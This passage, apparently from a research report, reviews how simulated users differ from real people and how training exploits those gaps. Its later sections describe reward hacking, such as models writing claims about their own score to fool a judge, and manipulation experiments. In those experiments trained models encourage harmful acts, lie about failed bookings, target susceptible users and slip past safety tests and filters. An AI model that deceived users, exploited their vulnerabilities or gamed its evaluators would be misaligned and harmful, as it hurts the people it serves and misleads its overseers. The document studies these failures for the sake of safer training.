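Comparing simulated users with people in general can hide large differences between groups of people. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. Each participant did four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent.

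The researchers had first run every retail task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then picked three tasks at each possible success rate, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. The average success rate with simulated customers on the chosen tasks was therefore 50%. The average with American participants was close, at 45.2%, but the rates at individual difficulty levels differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. On the tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On those where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

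Part of this error comes from how the study chose its tasks. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it still has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some tasks at the bottom level were therefore probably easier than their label, and some at the top were probably harder, so even a perfect simulator would have shown an error at those levels.

This problem can't explain the differences between groups, because every group faced the same set of tasks and the same simulated results:

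| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

The dialect gap in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers included only 22 people, so its figure is less certain. Among participants aged 18 to 34, simulations were also less accurate for Indians than for speakers of Standard American English (18.9 points against 13.0), but success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

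As in the larger study, Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users were more polite than real people, with polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns compared with 19.9% of people's. Simulated users also asked questions roughly twice as often. But the length and number of turns were similar, so simulated customers aren't always wordier than real ones. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for some of the worst-matched groups, a better result than with the elaborate prompt.

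They also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to judge who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% and the user alone in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. Human customers misunderstood, left things out or followed only part of the instructions, though some of these errors must again come from having to act out a written task. A developer who relied on simulated failures would work on the agent's own mistakes and might miss how poorly it handles users' mistakes. Handling those well matters in any relationship where one party is confused or upset.

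### A closer match for tutors and writing assistants

The most favorable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). It collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine language models on either a mathematics problem or a document such as an email or a blog post. Participants chose a problem or topic that interested them rather than being assigned one, and many had their own ideas about what to write. Afterwards they rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

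The researchers then simulated these users. A simple simulator was given the task and reasoned before writing each message. Others also received a profile that GPT-4o had extracted from the real person's conversation. A profile could describe what the person knew or preferred, how they wrote, and how they interacted, including whether they asked for clarification and how they gave feedback. GPT-4o rated the assistant in each simulated conversation. The researchers used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are in the same order, to compare how GPT-4o's ratings and the participants' ratings ranked the assistants at each level of difficulty or for each type of document.

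Profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing. In tutoring, replacing the person with a simulator that had a profile therefore lowered the correlation only slightly further, from 0.83 to 0.77. The simulated conversations were also far cheaper, at about 9 cents for tutoring compared with $5.33 for a person.

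The simulated messages also became more realistic. In tutoring, people averaged 15.5 words per message, compared with 89.5 for the simple simulator and 23.5 for the best profile-based one. Some habits were still hard to imitate, such as writing mathematics without special notation or making grammatical mistakes. Adding detail to a profile made the simulator worse at following the instructions about interaction. Similarly, the elaborate customer-service prompt improved some behaviors but worsened others.

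The profiles came from the same conversations that the simulators were supposed to match. They describe general habits rather than copying messages, but a note about how a person gave feedback may still reveal how the session went. A developer simulating a new user wouldn't have such a note.

The correlations are also weak evidence that the simulators can rank assistants of similar quality. In the writing task, people rated all the models similarly except two weak ones, which are easy to rank last. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulators on 18 assistants, 17 of the assistants received writing-interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10.

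When two participants worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, they rated the interaction differently in 85.3% of cases, and in 35.3% only one of them got the right answer. A simulator that reproduces the average learner would leave out much of this variation.

### Behaviors that simulators miss or invent

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured variety directly in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between assistants and people who had their own reasons for using them and weren't playing a role. They used each user's goal to start a simulated conversation, and did this with 24 simulators.

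The comparison has three steps:

1. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, reacted to answers, gave background and expressed themselves. The description leaves out the subject matter.
2. Software turns the descriptions into lists of numbers and sorts them into 500 clusters of similar behavior.
3. The researchers compare the share of real users in each cluster, P, with the share of simulated users, Q.

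One of their measures is the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / Q(c))

where the sum runs over the clusters c. If 4% of real users but only 1% of simulated ones fall into a cluster, it adds 0.04 × ln 4 ≈ 0.055 to the total. The measure grows when simulators miss common human behaviors. Reversing P and Q gives one that grows when simulators often do things people rarely do. A third, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, captures both kinds of error and is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

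Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence from real users on coding, at 0.246. On writing, it scored 0.466, the best result among general-purpose models. Comparing real users with other real users who had similar goals gave 0.028 and 0.020. For every simulator, a simple classifier could tell from the descriptions whether a user was real or simulated at least 90.9% of the time.

The team examined what the clusters for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding had in common. The model reproduced some uncooperative behavior well, such as rejecting a proposed solution, asking for another and pointing out errors. It missed users who were terse, businesslike and commanding, and it was friendlier than real users, with too many greetings, thanks and goodbyes. So simulated users can disagree about code, and their shortcomings are more in manner. A model trained only with them gets little experience with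 people who are curt but not hostile, and may mistake curtness for anger.

Some of the measured gap between simulated and real users may come from the assistants they talked to. The real users had talked to older assistants, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B, a 2026 model. Real people might also send fewer curt corrections to a better assistant. The human baseline compares real users with each other, so it doesn't have this problem, and it probably makes the simulated users look a little less realistic than they are.

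Simulators ranked quite differently here than in customer service. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the weaker models on the User-Sim Index. HumanLM-opinion came last on that index but was almost level with the best on coding, at 0.247. The two studies measure different things, but a developer can't assume that a simulator validated on one task will behave like people on another.

The simulators also resembled one another. In 30% of pairwise comparisons, the divergence between two simulators was below 0.10, less than half that between the best simulator and real users. Testing a trained model with several partners, as Yu and colleagues did with Sotopia-RL, is therefore a less independent check than it appears. Mixing simulators that differed from each other helped a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the coding divergence to 0.226.

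### Simulated patients and people seeking help

Counseling is closer to the relationships this report is about, because the outcome depends on whether the client opens up, resists or withdraws. It is also harder to study, since recordings of real sessions are private. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations with simulated depressed patients to conversations in which crowd workers or actors played the patient. It tested seven language models as patients in each of two existing simulation systems, with another model as the counselor.

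The simulated patients recovered too fast compared with the human ones. The researchers classified each message by whether the patient was stuck in the problem, beginning to reflect on it or showing real change. At every point in the first 16 turns, over 40% of the human patients were still stuck. Most of the simulated patients were no longer stuck by about the third turn, and by the fourth their messages were turning positive. At any point, 30% to 50% of the human patients wrote something emotionally neutral, but the simulated ones almost never did after the opening. The simulated patients averaged between 64 and 319 words per message, depending on the simulator, while the human patients averaged 18.

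Early recovery is a particular problem when the reward is based on the simulated patient's mood. If the patient cheers up by the fourth turn after almost any reply that is kind, the reward is weak evidence that the reply was good. Hoang and colleagues did not test whether poor replies also led to recovery, but their finding is a reason to test this before using such a patient as a source of reward.

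*Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) found that, in training for human counselors, simulated clients revealed their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than human role-players, who worked out what the problem was as they talked. The counselors adapted by mostly reflecting facts back to simulated clients and doing more to guide the conversation with human ones, so they practiced different skills with each. The same would presumably be true of a language model in the counselor's place.

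The other recurring gap is that simulated clients show too little resistance. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) describes resistance as behavior that avoids or limits the disclosures a counselor asks for, because they cause discomfort. It notes that virtually all clients show some, but that existing simulators are unusually open and receptive. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) finds that such simulated clients inflate the scores of language-model counselors, since superficial empathy is enough to keep them cooperating. Its own simulator adds resistance, but the paper warns that this may not cover passive withdrawal, and that one of its measures can miss a client who goes along with the counselor while changing the subject.

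### Plausible to an expert

Much of the evidence about simulated clients is expert opinion. Experts in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) found a simulated distressed client's concerns relatable but thought it too agreeable and polished, which left little chance to practice setting boundaries or repairing a strained conversation. Experts in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counseling in Japanese, said the clients showed little ambivalence or negative feeling and often accepted suggestions without qualification. These experts know what clients are like, and their opinions agree with the measured comparisons.

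But an expert who approves of a simulation confirms only that someone could react that way, not that people do or how often. In *PSI-Bench*, 20 mental health professionals saw pairs of simulated conversations based on the same patient and chose the one closer to how a real patient would communicate. Their majority choice matched the benchmark's ranking 91.7% of the time, though they agreed with each other only moderately (kappa = 0.43). This is evidence that the benchmark can tell better simulators from worse ones, at least when they are four or more ranks apart. It doesn't show that the better simulators are realistic, because no human patient was among the choices.

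Automated judges may also mislead developers of simulators. *PatientAct* (2026), another client simulator, scored higher than the best earlier system by 0.67 points for the quality of its resistance and 0.50 for the pacing of its disclosures. A language-model judge ranked the systems differently from people, rating a rival's resistance higher, possibly because that system chooses its resistant moves from an explicit scheme, which makes them easy for a model to recognize. A developer who used this judge to improve a simulator might end up with clients who resist in textbook ways.

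### What role-play leaves out

Most of the human customers and clients in these comparisons were acting too. A participant in a τ-bench task hasn't lost any luggage or money, so real customers may well be angrier than the participants were. Actors playing depressed clients could instead exaggerate depression if they hold on to the symptoms they were asked to portray. In either case, a simulator could match the role-players perfectly and still be wrong about people with something at stake. WildChat's users weren't acting, but they mostly wanted code or text rather than comfort.

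Withdrawal is especially hard to observe in paid participants, because they have a reason to stay until the task is finished. Forgiveness and trust usually take more than one meeting to develop, but the customer-service, tutoring and depression studies all look at single sessions. Their closest measure of trust is the question about using the agent again, which GPT-5.1 answered much more positively than people did. There is therefore limited evidence on anger and hardly any on withdrawal, forgiveness or trust.

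### Equal averages, opposite lessons

Even a perfect match in how often people do something would leave open when they do it. Suppose that assistants are candid in half of their conversations with users like Ruth and flattering in the other half. Among real users, 20% get angry after candor and none after flattery. A badly designed simulator does the opposite. In both cases the share of angry users is

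0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0% = 10%

The Dice score for anger would be 100, but a model trained to avoid anger would learn to flatter from the real users and to be candid from the simulator. Training depends on how a partner's reactions change with the model's behavior, and the User-Sim Index and the cluster comparison both average over these changes.

*ConvApparel*, a collection of human conversations with shopping assistants, allows a more demanding test. Its developers trained a simulator only on conversations in which the assistant performed well, then paired it with a poor assistant. They report that the simulator adjusted its behavior much as real users had. This is encouraging because it had never seen such treatment in training. But frustration with bad clothing recommendations is simpler than Ruth's anger, which came from a remark made for her benefit. A model being trained with a simulated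 user also keeps changing in response to it, and may arrive at ways of talking that no assistant in these comparisons had tried on a person.

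## How training exploits errors in a simulated partner

Training makes high-scoring replies more common, including replies that score well only because the simulated user reacts to them in a way no real person would. A simulator error that hardly mattered at the start can therefore become the basis of the trained model's main strategy.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a real user and a simulated user have had the same conversation so far. Let ε be the largest possible difference between their probabilities of sending any given kind of message next, which statisticians call the total variation distance. If 20% of real users would answer some remark with a message as curt as Ruth's "Fine," but only 15% of simulated users would, ε is at least 0.05.

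A distance of ε means that one can pair real users with simulated ones so that both members of a pair send the same message with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as they do, the trained model sees the same text from both, and one can pair its replies in the same way. The chance that a pair is still having the same conversation after n user messages is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Identical conversations get identical scores if the same scoring rule applies to both. The remaining pairs can differ by at most 1, since scores lie between 0 and 1. The expected scores with real and simulated users can therefore differ by up to

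1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.05 and ten messages, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. With twenty messages it is 0.64. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers the ten-message figure to about 0.10.

This is an upper bound, and the real gap may be much smaller. A simulated customer who says "thanks" too often raises ε without necessarily changing any score. But with a bound of 0.40, if training raises a model's score in simulation from 0.50 to 0.70, its score with real people could have gone up or down.

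Current simulators may differ too much from people for the formula to offer any reassurance. In the comparison by Mehri and colleagues, a simple classifier distinguished real users from simulated ones with at least 90.9% accuracy. If it saw equal numbers of both, its expected accuracy can't exceed (1 + d) / 2, where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of whole conversations, so d is at least about 0.82. Some of this distance comes from the different assistants the users talked to, and some has no effect on scores. Still, a developer can't conclude from such figures that a gain in simulation is real, and has to test it.

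### Errors where the model goes looking for them

The formula holds only if ε covers every conversation that the trained model may steer into, but a developer can measure ε only on conversations that have already taken place. Suppose a simulator is perfect in 99% of these and completely wrong in the other 1%, where the assistant praises everything the user says and the simulated user is delighted. Its average error is then 0.01. If training makes such conversations 50 times as common, the same simulator's average error rises to 0.50.

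When the simulated user also supplies the score, there is a second source of error. Let δ be the largest difference between the scores that a simulated user and a real one would give the same conversation. The possible gap becomes

δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

so a δ of 0.10 raises the earlier figure from 0.40 to 0.50. Both errors are present in RLVER, where the same language model writes the user's messages and sets the mood score. If both were zero, the simulated score would predict the human one exactly, but a model could still earn it by exploiting a human vulnerability.

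Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give a related bound for tasks that pay a reward at every step. If each reward is at most 1 and γ discounts later ones, the total can differ by up to

ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this is 5, where the highest possible total is 10. They also treat errors in the reward as a separate term, added to the errors in predicting what happens next.

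### Training the simulator against an adversary

Developers usually train a simulator to predict the next step well on average. Dann and colleagues point out that a simulator could be 99% accurate by this standard and still fail on a single step that a policy (a way of choosing actions) learns to reach repeatedly. They propose judging a simulator by its worst exploitable error instead. Their objective is

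min over simulators, max over policies: |V_real − V_sim|

where V is the total reward that a policy can expect. An adversary searches for the policy whose simulated score is furthest from its real one, and the developer adjusts the simulator to narrow that gap.

Nobody can check every policy, so the method works with errors at single steps:

1. A second network, called the critic, learns to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. This gives an estimate of how wrong the simulator is in each situation.
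2. A policy then acts in the real environment, with that error as its reward, so it learns to seek out situations in which the simulator fails.
3. The researchers record what actually happens there, retrain the simulator on the new data, and repeat the cycle.

Dann and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the worst gap between real and simulated scores is at most a constant times the largest total error such a policy can collect.

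In experiments with simulated physics, the method reduced prediction error on five control tasks by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in the regions where small changes have large effects. On the pendulum task, its average error was higher than with ordinary training, but its error in the sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. For four tasks, policies trained entirely inside the learned simulators came close to the best possible performance in all four real environments, whereas those trained in ordinary simulators failed in three.

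Applying this to conversation would be harder. Researchers can put a pendulum in any position without harming anyone. To learn how people react in the conversations where a simulated Ruth is least reliable, they would have to let a model lead real people into those conversations, some of which might involve heavy flattery or pressure. Dann and colleagues leave language models to future work, along with settings where researchers can't freely choose what data to collect.

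### A customer who phrases everything the same way

An experiment in *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a customer-service agent can come to depend on one simulated user. The researchers built thousands of tasks in which a simulated customer makes requests and an agent changes records in a database. One business-travel task requires a manager's approval for flights over $1,000. A program computes the reward by comparing the database with the correct final state. The reward doesn't depend on the customer's approval, so the agent can exploit the customer only through what the customer writes.

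The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. They changed only the customer's temperature, which controls how random a language model's wording is, using 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other. At temperature T, a word's probability is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T, so a word that is twice as likely as another at 1.0 is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely at 0.1. The customer's phrasing was therefore highly predictable at 0.1 and varied at 1.0.

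During training, the agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and reached them sooner. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used. The agent trained with the predictable customer kept its high scores throughout training when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. But when GPT-4.1 did, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the varied customer held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and eventually scored higher than the other agent.

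Zeng and colleagues conclude that the first agent had learned to exploit the predictable customer, for example by phrasing questions in ways that drew out extra hints. The curves could also mean that the agent forgot how to deal with phrasing it no longer encountered. Either way, more training improved the agent with one simulated customer and made it worse with another. Because GPT-4.1 is itself a simulator, the experiment doesn't show how either agent would do with people.

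These were also tool-use tasks with a correct answer. If a model can become dependent on a simulated customer's wording when a database determines the reward, it can do so more easily when the reward is the partner's mood. At a low temperature, a simulated Ruth might forgive the assistant whenever it used one particular apology, and training would not push it to learn another.

The project's main result also needs testing with a customer model that wasn't used in training. Its best model completed 79.5% of the tasks on τ²-Bench, up from 40.7% before training, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in training and in both tests. The researchers trained this model with the varied customer, so it may well have avoided the problem, but these two figures can't confirm that.

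### Talking to the judge

A model can also raise its score without influencing its partner. *OdysSim* (2026), a project that trains language models to simulate human behavior, used SOTOPIA as one of its training environments. The model learned to insert remarks about its own evaluation into the dialogue, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect. A person would find these remarks bizarre, but the judge scoring the transcript can mistake them for an assessment.

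The researchers added a language model that looked for such remarks and penalized them. The detected rate fell from about 20–25% to almost zero. This is good evidence that the penalty suppressed the crude version of the trick, but the detected rate would also fall if the model being trained found wording that the detector missed.

A different reward in the *OdysSim* experiments counted errors in replies meant to resemble what a person had written. The model's replies collapsed into "I'm okay" or "I'm fine," presumably because a reply with almost no content contains few errors. The researchers switched to scoring against written criteria and added rewards for matching the length and vocabulary of the real replies. The simulated partner was not at fault in either case, and a more lifelike one would not have fixed the problem.

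### Four ways to earn a good rating

The targeted-manipulation experiments by Williams and colleagues, which the introduction mentioned for their therapy chatbot, covered four kinds of conversation:

| Setting | The user's situation | What the trained model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a temptation such as gambling, theft or violence | To encourage it, and sometimes advise on how to do it |
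| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | To claim success, hide the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the dangers and nudge the user toward it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political position | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, played the assistant. A second copy of Llama rated the replies as the user would, except in the advice setting, where the team used GPT-4o-mini because they found Llama's ratings unrealistic.

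The researchers calculated each conversation's rating as an average of the scores from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the rating model gave each score. If the model put 60% on 8 and 40% on 6, the rating was 7.2. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if users had clicked thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had clicked thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples, then made replies like the good ones more probable. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated.

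Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem says she has thought about taking medicine from work, selling it, and replacing it when she wins. The trained model calls this a temporary loan, praises her for being proactive, and tells her to keep an eye on the inventory so that nobody notices. In the booking setting, admitting the error tended to bring a poor rating. One way the model avoided this was by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

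In the advice setting, the assistant could win approval more indirectly. After its first reply, a second model estimated how likely the user was to go through with the harmful act. If the user went through with it, the simulation treated the experience as a good one, which could raise later ratings. The assistant could therefore benefit from changing what the user did, which is closer to manipulation than agreeing with someone who has already decided.

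Some of this behavior carried over to new settings. A model trained only to give advice consistently lied about bookings. The pattern also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

### Finding the users who can be pleased this way

In the basic experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues then divided the therapy users into two groups. Users described in the background notes as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot would reward encouragement, while those described as independent preferred sound advice. In this experiment, the model learned to target the susceptible users, who made up only 2% of the total.

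Such a small group can have this effect partly because training counts only the top 6.25% of conversations as good. If the susceptible 2% of users gave all the highest ratings, they could supply nearly a third of the good examples (2 / 6.25 = 32%). The model also doesn't have to get lower ratings from the other 98%, as long as it can tell the groups apart.

The word "gullible" may seem too obvious a cue, so the researchers tried others, this time with equal numbers of susceptible and other users. In one version the groups differed only in their favorite color. The model learned to encourage people who liked red and give proper advice to people who liked blue, and it learned this faster than with the original cue. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

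They also gave both groups identical opening messages and no background notes, so the model had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it had. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with users who wanted sound advice. The model had become quite good at detecting which users would accept harmful behavior, though it still made errors. This version is the most relevant to companions and friends, who learn about a person mainly by talking to them.

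Standard safety tests barely detected the change. The researchers tested whether the models would change their quiz answers to suit the user, praise work that the user said they liked, or produce toxic text. Even models trained with only susceptible users often scored about the same as before. Models trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference, because the tests contain nothing that would identify a user as susceptible.

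The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% susceptible users to write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, although its training had not included written reasoning. In one case it reasoned that a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine needed a small dose to keep his job. When the researchers kept the man's history but gave him more reflective character traits, the model helped him resist. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at an answer, but a developer checking this reasoning for bad intent would mostly have found expressions of concern for the user.

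### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed examples of safe and unsafe replies from existing datasets into the training data. The harmful behavior in the therapy setting hardly declined, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But the models scored better on the safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

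The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove those it classified as harmful before the model was trained on them. The team tried four versions of this filter: a simple instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly the best.

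The filter worked poorly in the booking setting, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them counted as deception. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead, and the filter often let this through. For example, a question from the assistant about the weather in New York looks like ordinary small talk, and a user who gives up the trip will never discover that the booking failed.

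In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations. Those that passed were borderline, but training on them still taught the model to produce replies that the filter would have rejected. A filter removes some conversations, but user ratings still determine which of the remaining ones count as good examples. If users rate harmful conversations highest, the ones that get past the filter will be overrepresented among those examples.

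### Was the result built in?

One could object that the researchers made the simulated users exploitable and then found that training exploited them. In the therapy setting, they instructed the rating model to reward encouragement. The booking tool always failed. In the advice setting, harmful acts led to good experiences, though in reality they often don't, and the researchers themselves call this unrealistic. Under these conditions, it isn't surprising that a harmful strategy earned the highest reward.

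Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They consider the feedback plausible for at least a minority of users, and the 2% experiment suggests that a minority is enough. They argue that real feedback might be similar because people like to have their views confirmed, they often rate a reply before its consequences appear, they can't see everything an assistant does, and a few may reward bad behavior on purpose. The researchers did not test their models on real users because it would be expensive and, with subjects such as drug use, ethically doubtful. They point to a concurrent study in less sensitive areas by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating their answers.

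This reply answers part of the objection. A high reward for bad behavior doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it, especially when the model starts out well-behaved and explores only by random variation in its replies. Also, nobody told the model to treat users differently according to their favorite color. The experiment therefore shows something about training, but how common susceptible users are, and what they would actually reward, are still assumptions. Nobody compared the rating model's ratings with those of people who have such temptations, so the experiment also can't settle whether the rating model reproduced a human vulnerability or produced an artifact.

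The later experiment by Zhang, Xie and colleagues avoids some of these problems because its simulated users came from RLVER's environment, which other researchers had built to train empathy. In that experiment, a model that could see what users wanted also learned to target those who sought validation. Both experiments mainly used small models, so neither shows how strongly a leading model of 2026 would respond to the same incentives. Such a model may have more robust safety training, but it would probably also be better at inferring what a particular user will reward.

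Williams and colleagues trained on up to ten steps instead of one or two and saw no significant increase in harmful behavior, contrary to the expectation that longer conversations make it worse. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. That may be right, but their experiments don't yet support it.

### Varied partners

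Training with varied partners is the most natural defense against artifacts. Zeng and colleagues obtained their improvement just by raising the temperature. They suggest also using different underlying models, a range of personas, and users who interrupt or make mistakes, but they did not test these. A higher temperature varies what a simulator writes only within its existing tendencies. If DeepSeek-V3.2 forgives too easily, for example, raising the temperature mostly changes how it words its forgiveness.

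Mixing several simulators can make an exploit unprofitable. Suppose a certain kind of flattery adds 0.3 to the score with one simulator and costs 0.1 with each of four others. Its average effect is

(0.3 − 4 × 0.1) / 5 = −0.02

so training discourages it. But this works only if the model can't tell the five apart. If it recognizes the one that likes flattery, it can flatter that one and leave the others alone, for an average gain of 0.3 / 5 = 0.06. The experiment with identical opening messages suggests that a model can learn to do this within a short conversation. Varied partners also offer no protection against a habit that all of them share, and simulators built on similar assistants share many.

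Suh and colleagues describe a related approach from other areas of reinforcement learning, population-based training, in which many agents learn together and serve as each other's partners. They use a learned simulator instead, so that each conversation draws on a range of human beliefs, aims and ways of speaking. The simulator could supply differences that a developer would not think to write into a persona.

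### Several judges and a partner held back

Developers can vary the judges too. Suh and colleagues, who cite the targeted-manipulation experiments as a warning, use one group of language models as judges in training and another in testing. A model that has learned to exploit quirks of the training judges should get lower scores from the test judges.

How much several judges help depends on how far they make the same mistakes. If each of k judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation c, the variance of their average error is

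σ² × (c + (1 − c) / k)

If four judges make independent errors (c = 0), the variance of their average error is a quarter of σ², the variance of a single judge's error. If the correlation between their errors is c = 0.5, it is 62.5% of σ², and adding more judges with the same correlation cannot reduce it below half. Adding a human judge or a very different kind of judge would then help more than adding a fifth similar model.

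What the trained model knows about its rater also matters. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about a separate evaluator, so it can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general. A partner who also scores the replies reveals their tastes as they talk, which lets the model tailor its tricks to them. This is a reason to have a separate judge do the scoring, even if the judge is no more accurate than the partner.

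The model also needs to be tested with a partner that wasn't used in training, since only the test with GPT-4.1 revealed the damage in the experiment with the predictable customer. A developer could stop training once the score with such a partner starts to fall, but that partner would then have influenced the choice of model, so an independent final test would need a different partner.

Another approach is to limit how far the model may stray from the data. Dann and colleagues describe methods from control problems that penalize a policy for entering situations where the data are thin, or that train several simulators and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. In conversation, this would mean lowering the reward whenever different simulated users react very differently to the same remark, which would discourage the model from relying on one simulator's odd reaction. It might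 also make the model timid, because a candid remark to someone like Ruth is the kind that draws different reactions.

A developer can also correct the simulator itself. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) lists two simulator artifacts that training could exploit: a tendency to agree with the assistant's errors and an unrealistically consistent persona. It proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users, instead of using an ordinary assistant model unmodified. One round of correction may not be enough, since training keeps changing the assistant that the simulated user responds to.

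## Simulators trained on human conversations

Developers can train a simulator on what users have written instead of telling an assistant model to act like a user. These simulators sound much more like people, but they can drift from their assigned task. When a judge scores their realism during training, they may also learn to produce what the judge rewards rather than realistic behavior.

### Why an assistant makes a poor user

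Developers train assistants to give complete, well-organized answers and to go along with whoever they are talking to. Users type as little as they can, reveal what they want bit by bit, and leave when they have had enough. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompting an assistant to play a user can suppress the assistant's habits. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A person who asked because they didn't know would be unlikely to supply it, but GPT-4o, playing the user, avoided answering its own question only 39% of the time. In another test, the assistant couldn't answer and suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o kept to its original question in 71% of cases. It almost never ended a conversation where the real user had.

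The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better on all three tests, so a model that is better as an assistant can be worse at simulating a user. A simulated Ruth with these habits would stop talking about the food truck whenever the assistant changed the subject, and she would never end the conversation.

### Learning the user's side

Naous and colleagues built a simulator, UserLM, by reversing the usual training. Fine-tuning normally teaches a model to reproduce the assistant's messages, but they taught theirs to reproduce the user's. They used about 344,000 of WildChat's English conversations. GPT-4o first wrote a short summary of what each user was after. Training then increased

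Σ log p(uₜ | g, everything said before uₜ)

where uₜ is the user's message at turn t and g is the summary. After the assistant's last message, the correct output is a marker meaning that the user has left, so the model also learns when people stop.

Directing the simulator to a particular task requires a summary, but the summary must be vague, because the simulator just repeats one that contains every detail. For Ruth, it might be "wants support for investing in a friend's business," which leaves it up to the simulator when she mentions her husband and how she reacts to criticism.

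The researchers tested UserLM on PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. UserLM's perplexity was 7.4, compared with 36.3 for an assistant of the same size. UserLM also stayed in role 94% of the time and kept to its question 95% of the time. Starting from a model without assistant training gave better results than starting from an assistant.

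GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6 to 57.4 when UserLM played the user in 65 mathematics and coding tasks. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic. They may be right, but no people did these tasks for comparison, and UserLM's own mistakes could account for some of the fall. It added demands that weren't in the task, such as insisting that a function be called "rabbit," 44% of the time, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the user. Real users also add demands, but if a simulated Ruth invented a second loan halfway through, the assistant's earlier advice would look wrong when it wasn't.

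### Scoring what the user means

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *HumanLM* that models fine-tuned to reproduce users' exact words copied their style well but often took the opposite side from the real user. They therefore trained a simulator to predict the state behind a reply, which they divided into belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and manner of communicating.

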